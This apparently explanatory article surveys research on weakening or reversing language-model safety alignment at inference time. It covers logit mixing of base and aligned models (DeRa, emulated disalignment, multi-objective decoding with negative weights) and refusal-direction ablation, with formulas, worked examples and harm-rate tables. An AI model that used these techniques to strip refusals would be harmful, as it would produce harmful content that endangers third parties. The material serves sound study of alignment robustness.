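# Reversing Safety Alignment at Inference Time with Logit and Activation Arithmetic

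## Base models, aligned models and what open weights let a user change

Large language models learn to refuse harmful requests in a late stage of their training. People who run a model on their own hardware can weaken, remove or invert the effects of that training while the model generates text, often without retraining, by adding and subtracting some of the numbers it computes. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2024) combined the outputs of safety-trained models with those of the same models before safety training, and produced harmful responses at nearly twice the rate of the earlier versions alone. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) largely stopped 13 chat models from refusing by erasing one direction from each model's internal computations.

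Both studies used then-current models, such as Llama-2, Mistral and the first Qwen chat models. These are all open-weight models, which means anyone can download their parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and run them, change them or combine them with others. The base model is the version before safety training, which papers also call the pre-trained or reference model. The aligned model is the same model after training to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests.

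### From logits to the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

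where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Suppose a reply can begin with only two tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 3 and "Sure" with a logit of 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. Subtracting 4 from the logit of "Sorry" swaps the two probabilities without changing any of the model's parameters.

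Each token a model chooses becomes part of the input for the next, so a shift at the start of a reply can redirect the whole reply. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, compared an aligned Llama-2 model with a copy they had trained to answer harmful requests. The two models' next-token probabilities differed most in the first few tokens of the answer. When both models were given the same opening, the gap narrowed and more than half of their ten most likely tokens matched. An aligned model that has begun a harmful answer is therefore likely to continue it.

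### What safety training changes

A base model has learned to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data. Some of this data consists of example answers to imitate, and some of comparisons between a better and a worse answer. The resulting aligned model normally has the same architecture and vocabulary as its base, so a user can compare the two token by token.

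*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) examines a related kind of training, reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to mathematics problems. In two recent open-weight families, Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the models with and without this training differed mainly in the first two tokens of a response. Giving the 7-billion-parameter Olmo base model a suitable two-token opening raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. Training for refusal may work differently, but Zhao and colleagues also found the differences concentrated at the start of the reply. Both results fit the view that later training partly selects among behaviours the base model already has.

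Many developers publish the base model alongside the aligned one, and the Olmo developers also release training data and intermediate versions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how safety training produces needless refusals, uses base models for its main analysis because the researchers could control the training themselves, whereas companies do not disclose the data behind their official chat versions. Zhou and colleagues used existing pairs: Llama-2 with Llama-2-chat, Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, and two families in which other groups had done some of the tuning. One of their "pre-trained" models, Alpaca, could already follow instructions and lacked only the safety guidelines, so a base model in this sense need not be a raw text predictor.

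The labels "base" and "aligned" do not guarantee a particular behaviour. *Refuse without Refusal* found that an official 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model complied with about 70% of harmful requests. Base models sometimes refuse, so going back to one does not always remove safety behaviour. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal rates on harmful requests of 48% for the Llama-3-8B base model, 35% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 16% for Mistral-7B. Developers can also strengthen this tendency deliberately. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to the pretraining text, and the share of successful attacks on the resulting base model fell from 9.9% to between 1% and 3%, before any fine-tuning.

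### Activations and the residual stream

The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, then passes it through a series of layers to produce the logits. The intermediate vectors are its activations.

In the transformer, the design that these models share, the layers do not replace one another's results. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back. Leaving out some details such as normalisation, one layer changes the stream x in two steps:

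x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x′ = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits.

Because the stream is a sum, a user with access to it can add a term of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added at one layer remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. They analysed in detail only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but large transformers have an additive stream too. They also note that the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match and get the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions. An activation's component along a direction of length 1 is a single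 number, which a user can measure, increase or subtract. A refusal direction is one along which activations differ between requests the model refuses and requests it answers.

Changing activations alters an intermediate result that every later layer computes with, while changing logits alters the scores after the model has finished computing them.

### What each level of access permits

Security researchers classify access to a system as black-box, grey-box or white-box, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applies this scheme to AI models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) develop it in detail for outside evaluators in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Three situations matter for an ordinary user.

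| Access | What the user can see or change | Arithmetic it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Writes prompts and reads replies | None on logits or activations |
| Partial probabilities through an API | Also reads log-probabilities for a few tokens at each step | Calculations on those tokens alone |
| Full weights | Reads and changes logits, activations and parameters, and chooses how to pick tokens | Mixing the outputs of several models, adding or removing activation vectors, and writing such changes into the weights |

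The strongest models are in the first two rows. Their providers run them on their own machines, and customers can only send queries (*Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, 2025). The API, the interface that software uses to send those queries, may return the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of each token, but seldom more than that. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) identifies no commercial model whose API returned the complete set of logits.

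Providers can also reduce this kind of access. OpenAI documents an optional setting that returns the log-probabilities of output tokens, but warns on its reference page, *Create chat completion*, that support for such settings varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted a GPT-5 series error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

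The method of Zhou and colleagues requires the full output distributions of two models that share a vocabulary, but it doesn't change any weights. In principle, a provider could therefore expose itself to this kind of arithmetic without releasing any parameters, if it served complete logits for both an aligned model and an earlier version. Charnock and colleagues list full logits and versions without harmlessness training among the things an evaluator might receive, though under controls that a public API lacks. It is less clear whether the few probabilities that some APIs return would be enough. Both Zhou and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

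Activation arithmetic requires more access than logit arithmetic, because the user must alter the model's computation midway. In practice, the user needs either the weights or an interface that the provider has built for this purpose. A user who has the weights also controls everything around the model, and can remove the developer's system prompt and any filter the developer would have run on the replies.

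Jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning can also get around safety alignment. A jailbreak prompt is worded to get the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. It changes only the input, so it can work against a closed model. Fine-tuning trains the model further to change its parameters, which requires examples of harmful answers and enough computing power. Arditi and colleagues needed no training and no harmful answers, only a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues compared methods by the number of passes through the network, counting forward passes separately from the backward passes used in training, which take more computation. Automated prompt search took on the order of a thousand forward passes and a hundred backward passes, fine-tuning took about a hundred backward passes, and their own output arithmetic took a single forward pass. That count somewhat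 understates the computation their method needs, because it omits the earlier fine-tuning of a small unsafe model on which their main experiments relied.

### Removal, reversal and the scoring of harm

Removing safety alignment stops a model from refusing, while reversing it makes the model more harmful than its base model was. Zhou and colleagues' Llama-2 results show the difference. When instructed to behave maliciously, the aligned model gave harmful responses 2.1% of the time and the base model 21.3%. Completely undoing the safety training would return the aligned model to about the base model's rate, but combining the two models produced a rate of 37.0%. All three figures are averages over two automatic judges and three sets of requests, in which half the requests were harmless.

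An attack success rate above the base model's does not prove reversal, however, because base models also refuse some harmful requests, and those refusals can be removed. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as scored by a stated judge. Yu and colleagues only removed refusals, by switching off a set of components with under 1% of each base model's parameters. The rate rose from 48% to 91% for Llama-3-8B and from 33% to 89% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

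Harmful responses to harmless questions are a better sign. On harmless questions from one of the sets, a judge flagged 23.5% of the responses from Zhou and colleagues' Llama-2 combination, compared with 5.3% of the base model's. The researchers' explanation is that the malicious instruction to the base model tends to produce a few harmful tokens at the start, and both models then continue the harmful text.

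All these percentages depend on how researchers decided what counts as harmful. The simplest method searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a success when it finds none, without checking whether the reply is harmful. Arditi and colleagues used this as a refusal score but added a separate safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, since a reply without an apology may still be incoherent or innocuous. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an earlier paper's 43% success rate against GPT-4 from simply translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

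Their remedy is a score that counts both willingness and ability:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and a judge model rates the other two between 0 and 1. A reply that does not refuse, is fairly convincing (0.75) and has little specific content (0.25) gets 0.5, whereas phrase-matching would count it as a full success. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, phrase-matching overstated harm by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.16, and the new score was off by about 0.01. Souly and colleagues found that much of the overstatement arose because the prompts that were best at overcoming refusal also tended to make the models' answers worse. They tested jailbreak prompts, so the finding may not apply to arithmetic on logits or activations.

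Two serious judges can also score the same text differently. Zhou and colleagues report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17.7% of the Llama-2 base model's replies to one set of harmful requests, while Llama Guard flagged 44.7%. The moderation tool receives only the reply, but Llama Guard also receives the request, and a neutrally worded answer may look harmful only when read with the question. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six newer evaluators with human labels, using the same underlying judge model for the five that needed one. The best evaluator matched the human labels on 92% and 95% of responses in two datasets. Another did much worse on the dataset without refusals, where about a third of the replies it marked as successful were failures according to the human labels. Attack success rates from papers that used different judges are therefore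 a poor basis for a ranking.

Researchers now often report the components separately. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) scores refusal, harmful content and coherence individually, which helps to tell a model that has become safer from one that an intervention has broken. A small model may also score low on harm because it does not know enough to do damage. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests about crimes under US law, checked this for Gemma-2B. The model refused between 63% and 92% of the time, depending on the attack, but when an attack succeeded, its answers were about as specific as those of larger models.

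## Adjusting alignment strength by mixing two models' outputs

Developers decide how strongly to align a model before they train it, and trying a different strength normally means training again. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that anyone with both the base model and the aligned model can approximate other strengths without retraining, by mixing the two models' logits at each token. They designed the method, DeRa, to find a good alignment strength with little compute. With a negative weight on the aligned model, the same formula gives the reversed models of Zhou and colleagues.

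### The reward and the penalty

Write x for a prompt, y for a whole response, and π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives that response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A reward r(x, y) scores how good the response is. Often a second model supplies this score, having learned from people's choices between pairs of responses. Alignment training then looks for the model π that maximises

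average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the base model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is

KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]

This is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging.

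Without a penalty, a model can earn a high reward in unintended ways. Liu and colleagues showed this by training a summarising model with a deliberately crude reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. As they weakened the penalty, the reward rose and the summaries got worse. A model could get the maximum reward by copying 40 to 50 tokens of the source text.

DeRa's base model had been fine-tuned on example answers but not yet trained on the reward. According to the paper, a pre-trained model could be used instead.

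The maximisation has an exact solution:

π_align(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call the right-hand side π*, the quantity to maximise equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the solution.

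Alignment therefore multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on the response's reward. If β is 0.1 and one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log π_align(y|x) − log π_base(y|x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The left-hand side, called the implicit reward, is the log-probability of a response under the aligned model minus its log-probability under the base model. The term log Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. A user who has both models can therefore recover how any two responses rank under the training reward without seeing the reward model.

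Real training only approximates this optimum, and many chat models learned partly from example answers with no explicit reward. These models still have an implicit reward. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) relies on an earlier result that any fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward, measured against the model it started from. But a reward recovered this way covers everything that fine-tuning changed, including length, format and tone as well as refusal, so scaling it up or down scales all of these together.

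### The mixture formula

Suppose the developers had used a penalty of β/λ instead of β. The exponent in the solution would then be λ · r(x, y)/β. Replacing r(x, y)/β with the implicit reward plus log Z(x), and dropping factors that are the same for all responses, gives

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · [π_align(y|x) / π_base(y|x)]^λ = π_base(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_align(y|x)^λ

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1". The number λ is the alignment strength. At λ = 1 the formula returns the aligned model, and at λ = 0 the base model. At λ = 0.5 it describes a model trained with twice the penalty, and at λ = 2 one trained with half of it. Models aligned with the same reward and different penalties are thus all weighted geometric means of the same two models.

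DeRa applies the formula to one token at a time. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a number that is the same for the whole vocabulary, and softmax ignores such shared numbers. Multiplying powers of probabilities therefore amounts to adding logits:

z_λ = (1 − λ) · z_base + λ · z_align

The software runs both models on the same text, computes this weighted sum for every token in the vocabulary, applies softmax and picks a token. It then adds that token to both models' input for the next step.

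Consider a vocabulary of three tokens, "polite", "neutral" and "rude". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and the aligned model 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At λ = 0.5 each token's weight is the square root of the product of its two probabilities:

- polite: √(0.30 × 0.60) = 0.424
- neutral: √(0.50 × 0.38) = 0.436
- rude: √(0.20 × 0.02) = 0.063

These add up to 0.923, and dividing by that sum gives 0.46, 0.47 and 0.07. Other values of λ work in the same way.

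| Token | λ = 0 (base) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 (aligned) | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| polite | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| rude | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

Averaging the two models' probabilities would give "rude" a probability of 0.11 at the halfway point. The geometric mean is lower because a token gets a high probability only if both models give it one. Half the alignment strength therefore produces nearly three quarters of the drop in the probability of "rude" that full alignment produces. As λ falls towards 0, that probability rises slowly at first and then faster, until it reaches the base model's 0.20.

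### Why mixing token by token is an approximation

The derivation concerns whole responses. Using it exactly would mean dividing by a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to compute. DeRa rescales at each token instead, where the sum has only as many terms as the vocabulary. Multiplying its token probabilities along a response of T tokens gives

π_base(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_align(y|x)^λ / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

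where Z_t is the sum before rescaling at step t, such as the 0.923 above. The numerator is correct. But each Z_t depends on the tokens already chosen, so different responses end up divided by different numbers. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof of the same point for a single model whose probabilities a user raises to a power.

For λ between 0 and 1, Z_t equals 1 when the two models give the next token the same probabilities and is smaller when they disagree. Because the token-by-token mixture divides by Z_t, it gives more weight than the whole-response mixture to responses that pass through points of disagreement. Suppose a reply can open with "Thanks" or "Look", and both models give each opening a probability of 50%. After "Thanks" the models agree completely. After "Look" the base model continues rudely 90% of the time, while the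 aligned model continues politely 90% of the time. At λ = 0.5, the token-by-token mixture opens with "Look" in half of all replies. In the whole-response mixture, "Thanks" has a total weight of 0.5 and "Look" a weight of 0.5 × (√0.09 + √0.09) = 0.3, so only 37.5% of replies open with "Look". These replies get less weight because each is improbable under one of the two models, which the token-by-token mixture cannot take into account when it chooses the opening.

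Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, examine a closely related setting, temperature, which raises one model's token probabilities to a power. They call it a common misconception that this is equivalent to raising the probabilities of whole responses to that power. Temperature favours a token that leads to many mediocre continuations over one that leads to a few very likely ones, and raising whole-response probabilities does the reverse.

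Multiplying probabilities token by token can give very different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole responses. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities each way to find people who fit both. They compared the scores for 200 completions with GPT-2's own probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for whole-response products and 0.090 for token-by-token products. The token-by-token scores were too high for "a great guy", which starts with words that suit either opening, and too low for "Carl Sagan".

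A base model and its aligned version probably conflict less than those two prompts do. The error also depends on where in the response the models disagree. The rescaling at the first token is the same for all responses, so mixing would be exact for two models that differed only there. Zhao and colleagues found that an aligned model and an unsafe copy differed most in the first few tokens, which suggests a modest error for refusals, though they did not measure the error.

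Chan and colleagues use a more exact method that keeps many partial responses at once and reweights them as they grow. It converges on the whole-response mixture as the number of candidates increases, but it multiplies the computation. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that current samplers for powers of a single model's whole-response distribution do not reach their target distribution with realistic amounts of computation.

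### How DeRa performed

Liu and colleagues checked the approximation by retraining models with different penalties and comparing each with the mixture at the matching λ. In the length experiment, which used the small T5 model, the mixtures and retrained models earned similar rewards and produced summaries of similar length.

The harder test used a larger T5 model that summarised Reddit posts. The researchers varied λ from 0.5 to 10 and had PaLM 2, a Google model, choose the better of two summaries for each of 1,000 posts. Mixtures and retrained models won about equally often against the base model, even above λ = 1, where the mixture extrapolates beyond both models. The researchers also found from the mixtures that the original penalty had been too strong, and confirmed this by retraining with a weaker one.

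The results were less favourable on a second measure, how often a model gave a higher average log-probability to the summary that people had preferred. Mixtures and retrained models scored similarly at low λ but differed more as λ rose, and the researchers conclude that the approximation fails in the extrapolation region. A judge that only picks the better of two summaries may miss such differences.

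The experiment most relevant to safety used Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model built on Mistral-7B. The mixture complied with a request for help with payment-card fraud at λ = 0. At λ = 1/6 it produced a disclaimer about not condoning crime, followed by a general overview. At λ = 1 it produced strong advice against the idea and a warning about the legal consequences. At λ = 10 the output still contained objections, but words ran together and the text began to lose coherence. This single prompt shows that the tone can shift by degrees, but it doesn't measure how often harmful requests succeed at each setting.

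The quantitative results for Zephyr concern general quality. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10, the mixture did about as well as it ever would at λ = 1 and only slightly worse at λ = 0.5. That led the researchers to retrain Zephyr with twice the penalty:

| Zephyr-7B version | MT-Bench | Grade-school mathematics | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (example answers only) | not reported | 36.5% | 43.6% |
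| Retrained at half strength | 7.23 | 30.0% | 54.7% |
| Original aligned model | 7.37 | 12.7% | 57.5% |

Full alignment reduced the model's mathematics score by about two thirds. Half-strength alignment recovered most of that loss and kept most of the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. People can therefore have ordinary reasons to want less of a particular kind of alignment.

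In another example, PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments for and against a policy into prose without adding new ones. At λ = 0.011 it invented arguments, at λ = 2 it kept to the list, and at λ = 5 it copied the list word for word and inserted stray characters.

DeRa runs two models at every step, so it roughly doubles generation time and memory. Liu and colleagues suggest using it to find a promising λ and then retraining once at that value. They also tried averaging the two models' parameters, which leaves only one model to run, but the results were worse. *DeRaDiff* (2026) later applied the idea to diffusion models, which generate data such as images by removing noise in steps.

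### Weighting several objectives

A single λ scales everything that alignment changed. Developers who want separate controls can train one model per objective from the same base and give each its own weight. Liu and colleagues derived the general formula in an appendix. With weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which add up to Λ, the target is

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x)^(1−Λ) · π₁(y|x)^λ₁ · π₂(y|x)^λ₂ · …

When the weights add up to 1, the base model's logits cancel out, leaving a weighted sum of the specialised models' logits. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) develops this case into multi-objective decoding (MOD). MOD picks the token with the highest combined score at each step, or keeps several candidate texts. The models need to share only a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. One of the weights can be a harmlessness weight,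 which sets how much harmlessness counts relative to the other objectives.

For their safety experiment, Shi and colleagues trained two models from Alpaca-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared pairs of answers. One model learned from judgements about which answer was better, and the other from judgements about which was safer. The researchers varied the weights given to the two models' outputs and plotted helpfulness against harmlessness, as scored by separate reward models. MOD generally gave better combinations of the two than averaging the models' parameters, and slightly worse ones than retraining for each pair of weights. In another experiment, with three Llama-2 models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD with equal weights achieved 12.8% more total reward than parameter averaging.

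A mixture's score can fall outside the range of its component models' scores. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models, one of them tuned for safety. With three quarters of the weight on the coding model and a tenth on the safety model, the mixture had a toxicity score of 0.58, compared with 5 for the coding model alone, and a coding score of 45.1, compared with 41.7. With roughly equal weights, toxicity was nearly zero, but the coding score fell to 22.0, lower than any of the three models scored alone.

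The formula still works when some weights are negative, provided that they add up to 1. A negative weight asks for responses with a low reward on that objective. Shi and colleagues tried this with the two BeaverTails models, and the reward models gave these scores, where higher means more helpful or more harmless:

| Weight on "better" model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "safer" model | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
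| Helpfulness | 7.28 | 7.45 | 8.59 | 8.68 | 7.49 |
| Harmlessness | −8.26 | −11.96 | −13.47 | −13.78 | −14.88 |

Harmlessness fell at every step, with the largest drop at the first. Helpfulness rose slightly and then fell back almost to its starting level, so the text evidently remained usable. Parameter averaging with the most extreme weights produced a single repeated word. Shi and colleagues concluded that an attacker does not need to train an unsafe model, because a model that has learned a reward has also learned its opposite. They warn in their impact statement that misuse could lead models to produce harmful content.

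Two features of the experiment limit that conclusion. First, moving from (1, 0) to (2, −1) adds one unit of the helpfulness reward and removes one unit of the harmlessness reward, so the mixture favors outputs to which the "better" model assigns higher probability than the "safer" one does. The drop in harmlessness is therefore not the effect of the negative weight alone. Second, reward scores have no natural unit, so a fall from −8.26 to −14.88 does not translate into a share of harmful requests answered.

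Later papers also use such weights. *LLMdoctor* (2026) uses MOD as a baseline for balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) applies weights for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness during generation. It stores each objective as a small add-on to one shared 7-billion-parameter model instead of keeping a full model for each.

Moderate changes to a harmlessness weight can have small effects. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), which presents another method of balancing the two goals, includes example replies at weights of 0.8 and 0.5. When asked for a sexually explicit scene, the model refused in one sentence at 0.8. At 0.5 it also refused, but offered to help with a romantic scene instead. When asked about repairing a relationship, it gave the same advice at both weights but in a different tone. These are selected examples, and both weights are well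 above zero.

### Building the control into one model

Two papers from 2025 put both halves of the mixture into a single model. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) copied the model's first layer and placed the copy in front of the original. They set some of the copy's parameters to zero so that at first it passed its input through unchanged. Then they trained only this added layer on human preferences. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this meant training about 2% of the parameters.

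During generation, the software processes the text once with the added layer and once without it, using all the shared layers both times. It then mixes the two sets of logits with the same λ as in DeRa. Zhu and colleagues propose letting users adjust λ, much like temperature, because people differ in how much alignment they want, though this does not settle who should control the setting.

They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares replies to difficult prompts, the Llama 8B model's win rate rose from 3.6% at λ = 0 to 14.0% at 0.5, 24.4% at 1 and 34.3% at 2. Ordinary training of the whole model reached 26.2%. Other abilities declined as λ rose. Raising λ from 0 to 2 lowered Qwen 7B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 82% to 66% and its MT-Bench score for the second turn of a conversation from 7.01 to 5.58. Zhu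 and colleagues attribute the weaker second turns to preference data that contained only single exchanges. Using λ = 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second raised the second-turn score to 7.71.

In these results, "alignment" means how often a judge preferred the reply. The training data combined helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and none of the benchmarks counted refusals of harmful requests. The results therefore show that λ works as a control within one model, but not how much safety a user loses by lowering it.

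*Flexible Realignment*, a follow-up by Zhu and colleagues, compared the one-model version with DeRa at λ = 2, using win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Model | Ordinary aligned model | DeRa, two models | Added layer, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.6% | 9.9% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.6% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 36.3% | 34.3% |

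DeRa did better with the two larger models and worse with the two smaller ones. The added layer avoids storing a second set of parameters in memory, but the computation still follows two paths, which doubles the cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens and slows generation.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a single model to imitate the mixture at a chosen λ, which avoids computing two sets of outputs but fixes λ. They began with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a version of it that other developers had trained to solve mathematics problems more efficiently. The model trained to imitate their mixture at λ = 1.5 matched or beat the efficient version on three mathematics tests while using slightly fewer tokens.

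Behaviour may not change smoothly with λ. In another experiment they trained the added layer to answer mathematics problems briefly, so that raising λ shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 52% at λ = 0 with about 10,600 tokens per answer, and a small negative λ raised the score to 55%. It scored 43% with 8,700 tokens at λ = 0.5, but 11% with 700 tokens at λ = 0.75, almost the same as at λ = 1. About four fifths of the change in both score and length occurred between 0.5 and 0.75, probably because a small shift in the first few tokens can redirect the whole answer. If refusal works in the same way, a small reduction in alignment strength could have almost no effect at one setting and remove most refusals at another.

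## Reversing alignment with a negative weight

The mixture formula also works for values of λ below 0. Zhou and colleagues call this emulated disalignment. They write λ as −α, where α is a positive number, so the mixed logits are

z = (1 + α) · z_base − α · z_align

and the mixed probabilities are

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · [π_base(y|x) / π_align(y|x)]^α

The ratio in brackets is above 1 for anything that alignment made less likely and below 1 for anything it made more likely. The mixture therefore shifts the base model's distribution away from the aligned model's. The computation at each token is the same as in DeRa except for one sign.

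In the earlier three-token example, each token's weight at λ = −1 is the square of its base probability divided by its aligned probability:

- polite: 0.30² / 0.60 = 0.15
- neutral: 0.50² / 0.38 = 0.66
- rude: 0.20² / 0.02 = 2.00

After rescaling, "rude" has a probability of 0.71, more than three times the base model's 0.20. If the developers had trained harder against rudeness, the aligned model might have given "rude" a probability of only 0.002 and "neutral" 0.398. The weight of "rude" would then be 20 and its probability after rescaling 0.96.

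| Probability of "rude" | λ = 1 (aligned) | λ = 0 (base) | λ = −0.5 | λ = −1 | λ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder alignment | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Stricter alignment | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.96 | above 0.999 |

Reversing the alignment of a better-behaved model produces a ruder one. Zhou and colleagues started from the intuition that the more effort developers put into making a model safe, the more harm an attacker can do by reversing that effort.

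### The training run that the formula replaces

Someone who wanted a harmful model could keep the KL penalty from alignment training and reverse the reward, so that training maximises

average of −α · r(x, y) − KL(π ‖ π_base)

where r is the safety reward, in units that absorb β. The exact solution has the same form as before:

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(−α · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Substituting the implicit reward for r gives the mixture with a negative weight. Sampling from two existing models therefore approximates a training run that would take considerable computing power.

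The penalty keeps the output readable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an accidental version of such a training run, which produced "not gibberish but maximally bad output". A coding error reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have led to incoherent text, but the error also affected the penalty, so the model learned to write negatively while staying close to natural language.

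The derivation also requires that the implicit reward penalise harm. Zhou and colleagues checked this with pairs of answers to harmful questions that people had already ranked. In all four model families they examined, the implicit reward tended to be lower for the rejected, harmful answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a similar pattern in token probabilities. An aligned model gave a harmful text much lower probabilities than its base model did, and the aligned model's probabilities fell further as the text became more unethical.

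### Harm rates in four model families

In a study published in August 2024, Zhou and colleagues used four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. They drew 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests from each of three collections of user requests, and generated answers with five random seeds. They used two automatic tools, OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard, to flag harmful replies. In the mixture, they instructed the base model to act maliciously and kept the aligned model's default instructions.

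For comparison, the researchers gave the malicious instruction to each model on its own. They also tried a contrast that needs no aligned model. They ran the base model once with a malicious instruction and once with a benign one, and used the benign run in place of the aligned model.

| Family | Aligned model alone | Base model alone | Base model against itself | Base against aligned (reversal) |
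|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama-2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

According to the abstract, reversal doubles the base models' harmfulness. On these averages, harmfulness is 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as in the base models. Reversal had the highest rate in 43 of 48 subsets, each covering one model family, one collection, one type of request and one judge. The five exceptions were all subsets of harmful requests scored by OpenAI's moderation tool, which is given only the reply.

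Harmful and harmless requests contributed very differently to the averages:

| Family | Harmful requests, base → reversed | Harmless requests, base → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 32% → 43% | 7% → 22% |
| Llama-2 | 32% → 46% | 11% → 28% |
| Mistral | 27% → 38% | 3% → 16% |
| Alpaca | 42% → 62% | 13% → 53% |

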